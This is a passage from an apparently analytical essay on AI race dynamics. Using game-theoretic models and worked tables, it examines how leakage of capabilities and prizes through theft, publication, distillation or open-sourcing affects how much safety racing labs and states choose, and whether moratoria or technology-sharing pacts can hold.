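*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also covers complete leakage, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once and all of them work from the same technology. A laboratory that does more research then brings everyone's arrival forward equally and gains no advantage in the contest, so the term with κ disappears.

The first term also changes. When laboratories develop separately, each considers the danger its speed adds to its own stake but not to the others'. With shared technology, one laboratory's research changes the common arrival date and the common hazard in the same proportion. The laboratory therefore weighs the whole of V against r, the same trade-off that determines a common rule. The laboratories slow, without any agreement, to the coordinated pace of 69 months.

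If the whole prize were shared but research stayed secret, takeoff would last 55 months and the risk would be 12%. Sharing the technology as well adds another 14 months.

Publication in practice would weaken the incentive to race less than it does in Gan's model. If findings come out after a lag, the laboratory that made them has a head start until then, and any research kept private restores a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals, which the model omits, can also read the papers. The model also leaves out what laboratories spend on research, counting only the effect of their contributions on timing and danger. If laboratories had to pay for research, each would be tempted to let the others fund it, which should slow development even more.

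### How far to trust these results

The model takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research, as that scenario assumes. The model can therefore illustrate how a smaller prize changes the pace, but it can't confirm that the prize is what drives laboratories today.

The effect is larger when development is more dangerous. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule when racing carries a 75% risk, and 69% when it carries a 25% risk. These shares are high partly because Gan removes the contest first. If each laboratory already counted all the danger it caused, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap at the 75% risk level and 20% at the 25% level.

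Safety effort is fixed throughout at 5% of computing power. This is a serious limitation for studying racing and safety, because a laboratory under less pressure might slow down and also spend more on safety. When Gan imposes a safety share of 25% on everyone, racing laboratories use part of the extra safety to go faster. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%.

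Leakage may also add competitors. With the prize and κ held fixed, the required saving is 5.0% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, and the risk is 53%, 75% and 81% respectively. If a theft made half the prize common but also turned a laggard into a fourth serious contender, the required saving would be about 5.8%. That is higher than the 4.5% for three laboratories with half the prize common, but well below the 8.3% for three laboratories without the theft.

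For a leak to weaken the incentive to race, it must also reduce the prize for whichever laboratory wins. If only one laboratory had poor security, the others could still expect to keep everything they won. Gan finds that when a single laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

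In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms earn profits continuously and there is no final prize. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose two firms are level and have gone exactly as far as safety research can handle. If racing exposes them to a constant hazard, both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever when that hazard is at least

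(1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety research relative to the firms' top speed. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.1. If copying reduced the reward for a firm's own progress to α = 0.2, the threshold would fall to 0.05, and joint restraint would pay at half the danger. Each firm might still be tempted to break away, so this is not yet a prediction that they would hold back. But it does support the prize effect in a model where nobody is racing towards a finish.

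### Firms that race for a prize they expect to regret

Making the prize smaller may not stop a race, even when the prize already has a negative expected value. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed and raises the risk that AGI, once built, is catastrophic.

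They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Below that size, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. In an article from the authors' policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

According to UChicago Harris, the model assumes that being first is enormously valuable. A firm that hoped to win only a small advantage would have less reason to join a race it expected to end badly. This suggests that prize leakage would move resources from speed to safety, though the published finding concerns market structure and resources, not leakage.

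*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of investment timing. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to deploy as early as possible, even though they expect a loss on average. A more severe catastrophe makes this region larger. The result requires a race in which the winner gets a large prize and latecomers get little. Prize leakage weakens this condition by giving latecomers more. Reducing the winner's prize in such a race could therefore discourage early deployment when warnings about the danger do not.

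Leakage could also reduce firms' resources, for example if copied products cut their revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources may improve safety because firms can afford more safety work alongside development. A leak that reduced resources in a concentrated industry could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived.

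### The argument that better security encourages racing

If prize leakage weakens the incentive to race, preventing it should strengthen that incentive. *Hot Take*, a forum post arguing that securing AI laboratories could make things worse, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any trained model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only philanthropists would fund it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world lies between these extremes, and each improvement in security moves it towards the second.

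Security can give both sides more reason to win the race. The owner of a well-protected model can expect to keep its advantage, and its rival can no longer count on stealing the model after losing.

The formulas above partly support this argument. In the race with Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.6, if half the winner's advantage would have leaked to the loser without making the winner worse off, perfect security lowers the leader's safety from 1 to 0.5. In Gan's model, if half the prize had been common to all competitors, reserving all of it for the winner raises the risk from 49% to 75%. Both calculations hold everything else fixed, including the gap, although better security would also protect the gap.

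Security measures slow a laboratory down. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers who lose access to their workspace after a false alarm, can't run certain experiments and can't use the newest untrusted models to speed up their work. The last restriction will matter more once those models are as good as human AI researchers. This slowdown could offset part of the stronger incentive to race. Security measures could also hold back safety work, because studying how a model works internally may be especially difficult when little data can leave a secure system.

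### Why firms invest although theft is possible

*Hot Take* argues that state hackers could almost certainly steal models from the largest laboratories, so a company that built AGI should expect several governments to take it at once. But the paper also points out that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the declared aim of building AGI, which is hard to explain if theft makes winning worthless.

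People who want more security often believe that theft makes winning worthless. *Situational Awareness* argues in "Lock Down the Labs" that trillions of dollars of American investment would be worth nothing if China could steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets. This is an argument for protecting the investment, but it assumes that the trillions will be invested while security is still poor.

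One reply is that firms make their money before anyone steals the model. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly models lose value, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay to use models from many companies. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in its first year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. If a thief needed a few months to put a stolen model to use, the model would already be out of date.

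These numbers make the reply look stronger than it is. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, so a small share at the end could be worth as much as a large share at the start. Among leading models still on sale after a year, the median model's revenue on OpenRouter was only 8% lower. If a model's revenue stays roughly level for a year, three-quarters of that year's revenue comes after the first three months. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so large companies with their own contracts may stay with a model for longer.

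Zhang and colleagues distinguish a finished model from the capability that its developer carries into later models. That capability loses only about 40% to 50% of its value a year. Stealing a model's weights might therefore do little harm to a company that keeps improving its models, while stealing its training methods could hurt it for years. Early profits better explain why companies would still race when weights may be stolen than when know-how may leak.

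Early profits also explain investment in today's models better than investment in AGI. Investors who expect most of their return to come from AGI need some reason to think they will keep that return. Investors who expect to recover their money before then don't need one, but a leak at the end of the race wouldn't deter them either, and preventing it wouldn't make them invest more. So the more of the investment early profits explain, the smaller the prize effect must be.

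The need for chips is a better answer when the prize is commercial. The four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and Zhang and colleagues cite forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. Most of this spending goes on data centres and chips, which nobody can copy. As Banerjee argued, a thief without them could not serve the owner's customers at a competitive price. If stolen copies spread, their users would need hardware too, which could make the chips more valuable. This answer weakens as the thief acquires more chips.

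The effect of leakage on the incentive to race also depends on who takes the technology. An intelligence service that steals a model for its own use doesn't compete for customers, so the developer's investors can still keep the business, whereas companies that distil models do compete. Investment has been heavy even with distillation on the scale described in the US agencies' September 2026 advisory, which rules out the view that any leakage makes development pointless. Leakage may still reduce investment, which might have been even higher without it.

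Finally, the puzzle involves today's security but a future prize. Investors may expect laboratories to become much harder to steal from before building AGI. If so, credible evidence that security would stay poor should reduce investment, but none of these sources tests that prediction.

Together, the replies suggest that theft of weights takes only a modest part of the commercial prize, so protecting weights better would probably add little to companies' incentive to race. Theft matters more to governments, because a few stolen copies can end a military advantage and early sales don't make up for that loss. *Against racing to AGI* notes that losing the race is much less frightening if AI gives the winner no decisive advantage, since other countries may then catch up in time. Leakage is one way they could catch up.

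The same paper presents the case for racing, which it opposes, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two states gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If leakage moves an amount x from a lone racer to its rival and the other payoffs don't change, they get 4 − x and x. Once x exceeds 1, a state does better to hold back if its rival holds back, because 3 is more than 4 − x. If its rival races, it does better to race too as long as x is below 2. When x is 2, the lone racer has lost its advantage and both states get 2. The paper attaches little weight to its numbers beyond their order, but in this example even a large leak, with x between 1 and 2, makes mutual restraint possible without ruling out a race.

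## The net effect of leakage on risk

Most leaks have both a gap effect and a prize effect, and the net effect on risk depends mainly on how much technology leaks before the finish and how much after.

### The combined formula

In the race with public information, a leak shrinks the capability gap to (1 − λ)Δ and the winner's advantage to (1 − ρ)e. Putting both into s = Δ/e gives

s = (1 − λ)Δ / [(1 − ρ)e],

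up to a maximum of 1.

Leakage therefore lowers safety if λ is greater than ρ and raises it if ρ is greater than λ. If they are equal, the two effects cancel. In the earlier race with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5 without leakage. It falls to 0.33 if λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, rises to 0.75 if the values are swapped, and stays at 0.5 if both are 0.5.

The change in safety depends on the ratio of 1 − λ to 1 − ρ, so a small difference between λ and ρ matters much more when almost everything leaks. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, safety falls by about 5%. With λ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, the difference is also 0.05, but safety falls by half.

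A leader that already chooses total safety can't become safer, but prize leakage lets it lose more of its lead before it has to cut precautions. If it is 1.6 ahead and e = 0.8, it can lose half its lead when ρ = 0 and three-quarters when ρ = 0.5.

The formula assumes that prize leakage helps the loser without taking anything from the winner. If the winner loses the leaked amount and the loser gains nothing, less gap leakage is enough to make the race more dangerous. Suppose that e = 0.6 and half of the winner's advantage leaks. The race becomes more dangerous once λ exceeds 0.5 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. At λ = 0.4, a leader that was 0.3 ahead before any leakage would raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.6 in the first case and cut it to 0.42 in the second.

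### Equal leakage in the three information cases

The other two formulas combine in the same way. With no information, s = (1 − λ)µ/[(1 − ρ)en]. With private information, s(x) = (1 − λ)x/[(1 − ρ)e(n − 1) + 1]. For two teams at full enmity with µ = 2, the risk formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these results:

| Leakage | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
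| None | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.229 |
| λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.417 |

Teams with no information start at total safety, so prize leakage can reduce risk only after gap leakage has raised it. With public information, equal leakage leaves the leader's safety unchanged in every race, so the average risk stays at 0.417.

With private information, equal leakage raises the risk from 0.333 to 0.556, because lower enmity improves safety less than proportionally. At full enmity, as in the original race, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 overtakes rivals up to 0.02 stronger. When enmity falls to 0.5, all teams add precautions but the strong ones add most, so the same cut overtakes rivals up to 0.03 stronger. The advantage of winning over losing halves, but because each cut now overtakes stronger rivals, safety rises by only a third.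 Gap leakage still halves safety, so the winner's average safety falls overall from 0.667 to 0.444.

To cancel gap leakage with private information, ρ has to equal

λ[1 + 1/(e(n − 1))].

For two teams at full enmity, the prize leakage needed to offset λ is twice λ, so if more than half of the gap leaks, no amount of prize leakage is enough. With five teams, it is only 1.25 times λ. The difference between public and private information grows as leakage increases. If λ and ρ are both 0.9, the risk for two teams is still 0.417 with public information, but 0.88 with private information. Real laboratories are somewhere between the two cases, since they can test one another's released models but not internal ones.

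### How the timing of a leak decides its effect

If the laggard steals the leader's current model before the finish, but the leader discovers the theft and blocks access to the finished system, then λ is positive and ρ is zero. Safety therefore falls unless the leader had a surplus lead. In the earlier example of a copy that gets old, a complete theft one year before the finish gave a λ of about 0.67. In the race with a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, that theft would cut the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.17.

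**A leader may be open now but expect to be secure at the end.** It publishes its methods or protects them poorly, and plans to secure everything before it builds the system that decides the race. The gap narrows while the leader stays open, but the prize keeps its full value. The formula applies in the same way as for the theft, although here the leader has chosen the leak and it may last for years.

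Many laboratories may be in this position. According to *Situational Awareness*, the leading American laboratories compared their security with that of ordinary technology start-ups, although they said they were building something of military importance. A leader can also be wrong about its future security, as players in the simulation games often were. A theft that nobody expected has no prize effect. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, discovering such a theft late in a race could also start a conventional or even a nuclear war, a danger that neither λ nor ρ includes.

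When information is public, the laggard's expectations matter more than the leader's, because how cautious the leader can be depends on how willing the laggard is to stay behind. A laggard can accept losing if it expects to copy the winner's system, but not if it believes the leader will be secure by then. The leader also has to know what the laggard expects, or it won't add the precautions that the laggard's willingness to wait would allow.

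**If the loser copies the winner's system soon after the win**, λ is zero and ρ is positive, so safety rises. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, describes this case for a race between states and, like *Hot Take*, concludes that better security could give both sides more reason to race. The post presents this as one plausible effect and doesn't claim that security is harmful on balance.

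The faster the winner can use its advantage, the sooner the copy has to arrive. If the advantage builds up evenly over two years and the loser has a copy after six months, ρ is 0.75. In the race with a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, that is more than enough for total safety. If the winner can use its system to disable the loser's weapons or computer networks within weeks, a copy after six months is too late to help, and ρ is close to zero.

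Also, a rival that can copy the finished system can usually copy some earlier ones. Distillation comes closest to an exception, if the leader develops its models internally and releases only the last one. A spy inside the laboratory would probably have been there during the race too, which would make λ positive as well.

Security that improves in stages may protect the prize before it protects the gap. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* points out that each improvement reduces the number of thieves who can compete with the owner. The least skilled thieves are the easiest to stop, and few of them are contenders in the race, so stopping them lowers ρ but does not change λ. Only security that can stop a rival state or laboratory lowers λ. The early stages could therefore make a race more dangerous, though probably only slightly, because weak thieves take only a modest part of the prize and pass little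 of it to the team that lost.

### When strong security arrives

In one online exchange about protecting model weights, the participants disagreed about which of these cases is realistic. One was unsure whether better security makes a race safer, because a country that can't steal its rival's model also can't check how good it is, and may race out of fear. If two equal rivals each see a 30% chance that the other is well ahead, both may invest more, see each other doing so, and invest more again. The same participant added, as a smaller point, that an all-out sprint is less tempting if the other side can catch up almost immediately.

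Another participant replied that what matters is when a laboratory gets extremely strong security, not whether it does. In this participant's scenario, a company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, for commercial reasons and despite the risk of theft. China steals the model at once. The US government then secures the company, so later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster and the United States has to race to stay ahead. If the company had had strong security earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

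The combined formula makes it easier to see what divides them. Suppose that weak security leaks half of the capability gap before the finish and half of the winner's advantage after it. In the race with a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, there are three possibilities:

| When the leader becomes secure | λ | ρ | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything leaks | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the gap has narrowed, but before the finish | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
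| Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Security that arrives late is worse than either early security or none. Better security can therefore increase risk if the leader would otherwise never be secure, but securing the leader earlier can reduce risk if it would otherwise become secure late.

The first participant expected no security. Protecting weights from a determined state would be unprecedented, because a model in use needs either internet access or thousands of people who can reach it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, gives some support to this view. It reports that most laboratories were at security level 2 or 3, and that stopping the most capable states takes level 5, which could require five years of research and a huge investment. If the decisive system arrives before then, the winner probably won't be able to keep it from one of those states.

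Weak security would still do harm, because with ρ below λ the race is more dangerous than one without leakage. A laggard without enough chips may also gain more from the leader's methods during the race than from a copy of the finished system afterwards. The talk summary also supports starting a five-year programme early, because starting it late in the race could produce the worst outcome in the table. The second participant considered whether a laboratory without strong security would have to pause to install it, which would slow the race. They doubted that the laboratory would pause, and noted that a pause then would come too early, since the best time to stop is when the laboratory already has a very capable AI to help with safety work.

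A third participant worked through an example of an early theft. A leading developer has an AI that can automate 90% of AI research, and needs eight more months at full speed to reach superintelligence. A rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power. If the rival steals the AI, it will probably need 40 months, but the leader is uncertain about this, and its 80% range for the rival's arrival begins at five months. Without the theft, the range would begin at 17 months, so the leader could add nine months of safety work and negotiation and still expect to finish first in almost any case. With the theft, the leader has no time it can safely spare. A leak can thus remove a leader's caution even if the leader will most likely win by years.

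The first participant's main argument, that theft lets rivals check on each other, concerns information more than λ or ρ. The risk table partly supports it. If half of the gap and half of the prize leak, the risk is 0.556 when capabilities stay private and 0.417 when the leak also makes them all public. But the risk is lower still, at 0.333, in a race with private information and no leakage. Checking without theft would be better. Another participant suggested giving rivals limited access to each model, but a rival can't easily tell whether the model it has access to is the owner's best one.

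### Leakage and the choice between racing and a moratorium

The race model lets teams adjust their safety by small amounts. Governments may instead have only two options, racing towards superintelligence or pausing, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Halving the frontrunner's lead, Δ, in that model corresponds to λ = 0.5, and halving the winner's advantage, W, corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss, and −C for a catastrophe, whoever caused it. A state that pauses cannot cause a catastrophe, but it gives up 0.15 of its score relative to a rival that races. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of winning follows the logistic curve with noise σ.

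A moratorium is an equilibrium if neither state wants to race while the other pauses. The laggard decides this, because it is less likely to win a contest in which both pause and has more to gain by breaking away. It prefers to keep the moratorium if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))P − 1,

where e is the mathematical constant and P is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both pause. With σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.18WP − 1. A smaller lead reduces P, so a laggard with a fair chance of a safe win has less reason to gamble. A smaller W reduces what the gamble can win.

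If the laggard races and σ = 0.1, the frontrunner races only if C is below about 19.7W(1 − P) − 1. A smaller lead raises this threshold, because a frontrunner that pauses while the laggard races is then more likely to lose. Gap leakage therefore makes the laggard more willing to join a moratorium, but it also makes the frontrunner more willing to race if the laggard does. Prize leakage makes both more willing to pause.

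The table uses Δ = 0.3 and W = 1. The two thresholds come from the published formulas, and the risks follow from the equilibrium at each value of C.

| Leak | Moratorium is an equilibrium if C is at least | Mutual race is an equilibrium if C is below | Risk at C = 1 | Risk at C = 2 | Risk at C = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | never | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Half of the gap | 3.23 | 2.60 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
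| Half of the winner's advantage | 1.47 | never | 2.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Half of both | 1.12 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0 | 0 |

Without leakage, a moratorium requires both states to consider a catastrophe almost four times as bad as a safe win is good. Below that threshold, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The laggard wins 18% of the time, and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so the chance that the laggard wins and causes a catastrophe is 2.7%.

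If half of the gap leaks, a frontrunner that paused would have an even chance against a racing laggard. At C = 1 or C = 2, the frontrunner therefore races too, and the risk rises to 15%. At C = 3.5, the same leak leads the laggard to join a moratorium, which removes the risk. Prize leakage never raises the risk in these examples.

Halving both parameters lowers the threshold for a moratorium from 3.93 to 1.12, which is more than either change does alone. At C = 2, this turns Subversion into a moratorium. C = 1 is still below the threshold, and the frontrunner pauses with only an even chance of winning, so the risk rises from 2.7% to 7.5%. The rule that equal leakage cancels out doesn't hold in this model, because the result also depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be.

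If leakage narrows the gap much further, so that Δ falls below about 0.13 at this level of noise, a moratorium and a mutual race are both equilibria for some values of C. With no gap left and W = 1, a moratorium is an equilibrium if C is at least 1.59, and a mutual race is an equilibrium if C is below 8.86. Between these values, each state would pause only if it were sure that the other would, so the outcome depends on trust and on whether each can check that the other has stopped. Halving W as well lowers the two thresholds to 0.29 and 3.93, which makes a moratorium easier to reach but doesn't remove the problem of trust.

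Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. They may be right, but we can't tell from this evidence whether governments put C closer to 1 or to 3.5. The difference matters because, in the table, a leak of half the gap is very harmful at one of these values and very beneficial at the other.

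The model may also make prize leakage look too safe. In the model, the race stops once one state has superintelligence, so only the winner's precautions matter. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might later develop its own. A loser that copies the winner's system would also have superintelligence, and could cause a catastrophe that the 15% doesn't include.

### Why complete leakage gives opposite results

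In the original race model, safety falls to zero if the whole capability gap leaks. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that immediately publish everything slow down to the pace that a common rule would set. Both results describe complete leakage, but the first is about the capability gap and the second is about what laboratories publish.

In the race model, only prior capability leaks, so either of two equally capable teams can win outright by cutting safety slightly, and they undercut each other until no precautions are left. In Gan's model, the gains from hurrying also leak, so no laboratory can use them to get ahead. Laboratories slow down even though leakage does not reduce the prize.

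The race model gives a similar result if progress leaks, since two equal teams then choose total safety before λ reaches 1. Most of the disagreement between the models therefore comes from their different assumptions about what leaks. The rest comes from shared technology, which makes each of Gan's laboratories consider the whole danger rather than only its own share.

Zero safety also requires that some of the prize remains. If λ and ρ are both 1, the combined formula becomes zero divided by zero. The teams are level and don't care which of them wins, so neither gains by cutting safety, and both would prefer total safety. But any common safety level is an equilibrium, because a team that adds precautions on its own only lets its less careful rival win. The teams would still have to agree to be safe, though neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

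The coordinated pace is the best common pace for the laboratories, but it may not be best for everyone else, because Gan leaves out losses to the public. It also depends on immediate publication. In the main example with three laboratories, a one-month head start raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 35%, and a six-month head start raises it to 44%. Delaying publication by a month would therefore leave little incentive to race, but delaying it by six months would restore much of that incentive.

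Both results apply when a foreign rival reads the papers but publishes nothing. The publishing laboratories slow down because they can't get ahead of one another, while the rival gains on all of them. Gan therefore notes that publication meant only for domestic laboratories would also require limiting foreign access.

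## Leakage as a choice of the leader

The calculations so far treat λ and ρ as given, but a leader can partly choose them. It can raise them by sharing or publishing its technology, or lower them by spending money on security. Its choice depends on what it gets in return.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, study a leader that gives a laggard technology so that the laggard stays out of the race. Two states build up units of AI knowledge. At some level of knowledge, which neither knows in advance, a state discovers "transformative AI" and the race ends. Until then, each period has four stages:

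1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. Both states learn whether a discovery has produced transformative AI.
4. If it has not, the state that is ahead decides how many units to give the other.

Each unit of knowledge is valuable even before the race ends. The states split the benefit if they both have the unit, and the leader keeps all of it if only the leader has the unit. Units that the laggard receives carry no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested them.

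Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older unit after each new discovery. If the laggard starts researching or the leader stops sharing, the pact ends for good and both states act as they would have without it, which often means a race. The leader doesn't share the final discovery, so it keeps the whole prize and ρ is zero. The gap doesn't shrink either. In a race, both states would advance at the same average rate, and under the pact the shared units replace the laggard's own research.

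In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research produces a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A leader researching alone therefore needs 25 periods on average to develop it. Each state that does research causes failures that lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period. By staying out, the laggard avoids losing 1.25 per period but gives up its chance of winning. In every period after the race, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4.

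In this example, the pact works only if the gap is exactly two units. If the gap is one unit, the laggard refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

They also find that higher stakes can make a pact easier to reach. If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader has too little to fear from a race and always refuses. The Goldilocks effect also occurs only if the immediate benefits of AI knowledge are in a middle range. If the benefits are low enough, a large gap prevents a race, because a distant laggard either gives up on its own or accepts a pact. If they are high enough, both states race at any gap.

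### Why cash can fail where technology works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. The gap would then grow with each discovery the leader made. Suppose a laggard six units behind would give up even without payment. Once the gap reached six, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A laggard five units behind would expect this and start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would expect that in turn and stop paying at an even smaller gap, and the same reasoning, repeated for smaller gaps, could rule out the deal from the start. A single large payment at the beginning doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and race.

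If the leader shares technology, the laggard stays two units behind and could resume racing at any time with the same prospects as before. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Paying the laggard cash instead works in some cases, including a few where sharing technology doesn't, but it tends to fail when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far off.

Stafford and Trager also test the pact with weaker monitoring. If the laggard can do research in secret, the pact still holds for some parameter values, because research costs money and a failure would expose it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one unit at fixed intervals. This arrangement may collapse if the leader discovers nothing for a long time, because the leader then has nothing left to share and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

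Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The original American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade. The final 1968 version also promised these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

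The negotiations support the claim that capable laggards demand technology in return for restraint. They are weaker evidence that the technology restrained these countries, because many also had the protection of an ally's nuclear weapons. Some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes this less likely. The nuclear powers also differ from the leader in the model because they had already won their race.

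### How theft differs from a pact

Theft also gives the laggard the leader's technology, but the laggard promises nothing in return and keeps doing its own research. The stolen technology adds to its discoveries, so the gap narrows. The leader can't punish the laggard by withholding the next unit of technology, and the laggard may steal the final discovery too.

A laggard that can steal technology also has less reason to give up research in exchange for it. Better security can therefore make a pact more attractive. Stafford and Trager similarly argue that sanctions which stop a dangerous technology from spreading preserve the value of sharing it with states that cooperate.

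A theft could also change whether the two sides can agree. In the example, a theft that narrowed the gap from three units to two would give the leader a reason to offer a pact, while a theft that narrowed it from two to one would give the laggard a reason to refuse.

Sharing technology can sometimes hold back a rival without any agreement. In the model of *Some like it free*, a paper on why innovators give away their technology, rivals that receive it free choose to wait and imitate instead of investing in research at the same time as the innovator. Because no agreement binds them, they can go back to research whenever waiting stops being worthwhile.

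### Why laggards open their models first

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) ask in *Why Open Source?* when a team would open its model to everyone without getting a promise in return. They assume that the winner takes everything, so a team's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival.

A team that opens its model moves forward by δ, because outside developers fix and extend the model and a better reputation helps with recruitment. Its rivals also move forward, because they can learn from the model and build on it. When team i opens its model, team j gains bᵢⱼ. (Mladenovic and colleagues write this gain as Δᵢⱼ, but Δ already stands for the capability gap here.) Team i benefits from opening its model if δ is larger than the resulting rise in the position of its best rival, which may be a different team after the opening.

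Suppose three teams, A, B and C, are at positions 10, 8 and 4, and each gains 1 on its own. If A opens its model, B gains 3 and C gains 5. If B opens its model, A gains 1.5 and C gains 3. If C opens its model, A gains 0.2 and B gains 0.5.

| Team that opens its model | A's position | B's position | C's position | That team's payoff if it stays closed | Its payoff if it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
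| None | 10 | 8 | 4 | – | – |
| A | 11 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 11.5 | 9 | 7 | −2 | −2.5 |
| C | 10.2 | 8.5 | 5 | −6 | −5.2 |

Only C gains by opening its model. A would lose its whole lead over B, and B would move forward by 1 but push A forward by 1.5. C gains 1 and pushes its best rival, A, forward by only 0.2. Once C has opened its model, A and B still do better by staying closed, so it is an equilibrium for C alone to open.

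C loses nothing by helping B, because B stays behind A. But B learns more from C's model than A does, so A's lead over B shrinks from 2 to 1.7. A laggard that opens its model can therefore narrow the gap that limits the leader's safety, even if the leader shares nothing.

The conclusion that laggards open first depends on the assumption, which Mladenovic and colleagues call reasonable, that leaders learn little from weaker teams. If C had found a training method that would move A forward by 2, C would stay closed too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) supports the general pattern with a two-period model. A developer that is certain to lose the second period chooses maximum openness in the first, while one that wants to keep winning has to limit its openness.

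Mladenovic and colleagues define the best outcome for society as the one with the most total progress, and their teams make no choice about safety. By this measure, the most valuable single decision in the example would be for A to open its model, which would raise total progress from 22 to 31 and put A and B level. But in the original race model, two level teams that know each other's capabilities take no precautions, so this decision would also be the most dangerous. This is less of a problem if every laboratory publishes at once, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, because then no laboratory can get ahead by hurrying.

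### Revealing progress without sharing technology

A leader can also reveal its progress to rivals without giving them the technology, so λ stays at zero. This matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each of two firms keeps to the pace of safety research only while it believes the other is doing the same.

Let L be the lag between developing a model and deploying it, when the rival can first observe it. As before, g is the speed of safety research as a share of a firm's top speed. A firm that keeps to the agreed pace moves at speed g, and one that secretly races moves at speed 1. When its rival finds out, the cheating firm has built a lead of

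L(1 − g).

Both firms then race at the same top speed, so the rival never closes this gap. A period is the time a racing firm needs to advance by one unit of capability. If g = 0.5 and the lag is two periods, the lead is 1 unit.

Whether such a lead is worth a race depends on the danger. Take the earlier values, in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.3 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.1. Suppose that racing exposes both firms to a constant hazard and that they discount future profits by 0.25 per period. The published formula then gives the longest lag at which restraint can survive:

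| Hazard per period | Longest lag, in periods | Lead from cheating at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Restraint fails at any lag | – |
| 0.11 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.12 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.14 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.15 or more | Restraint can survive any lag | – |

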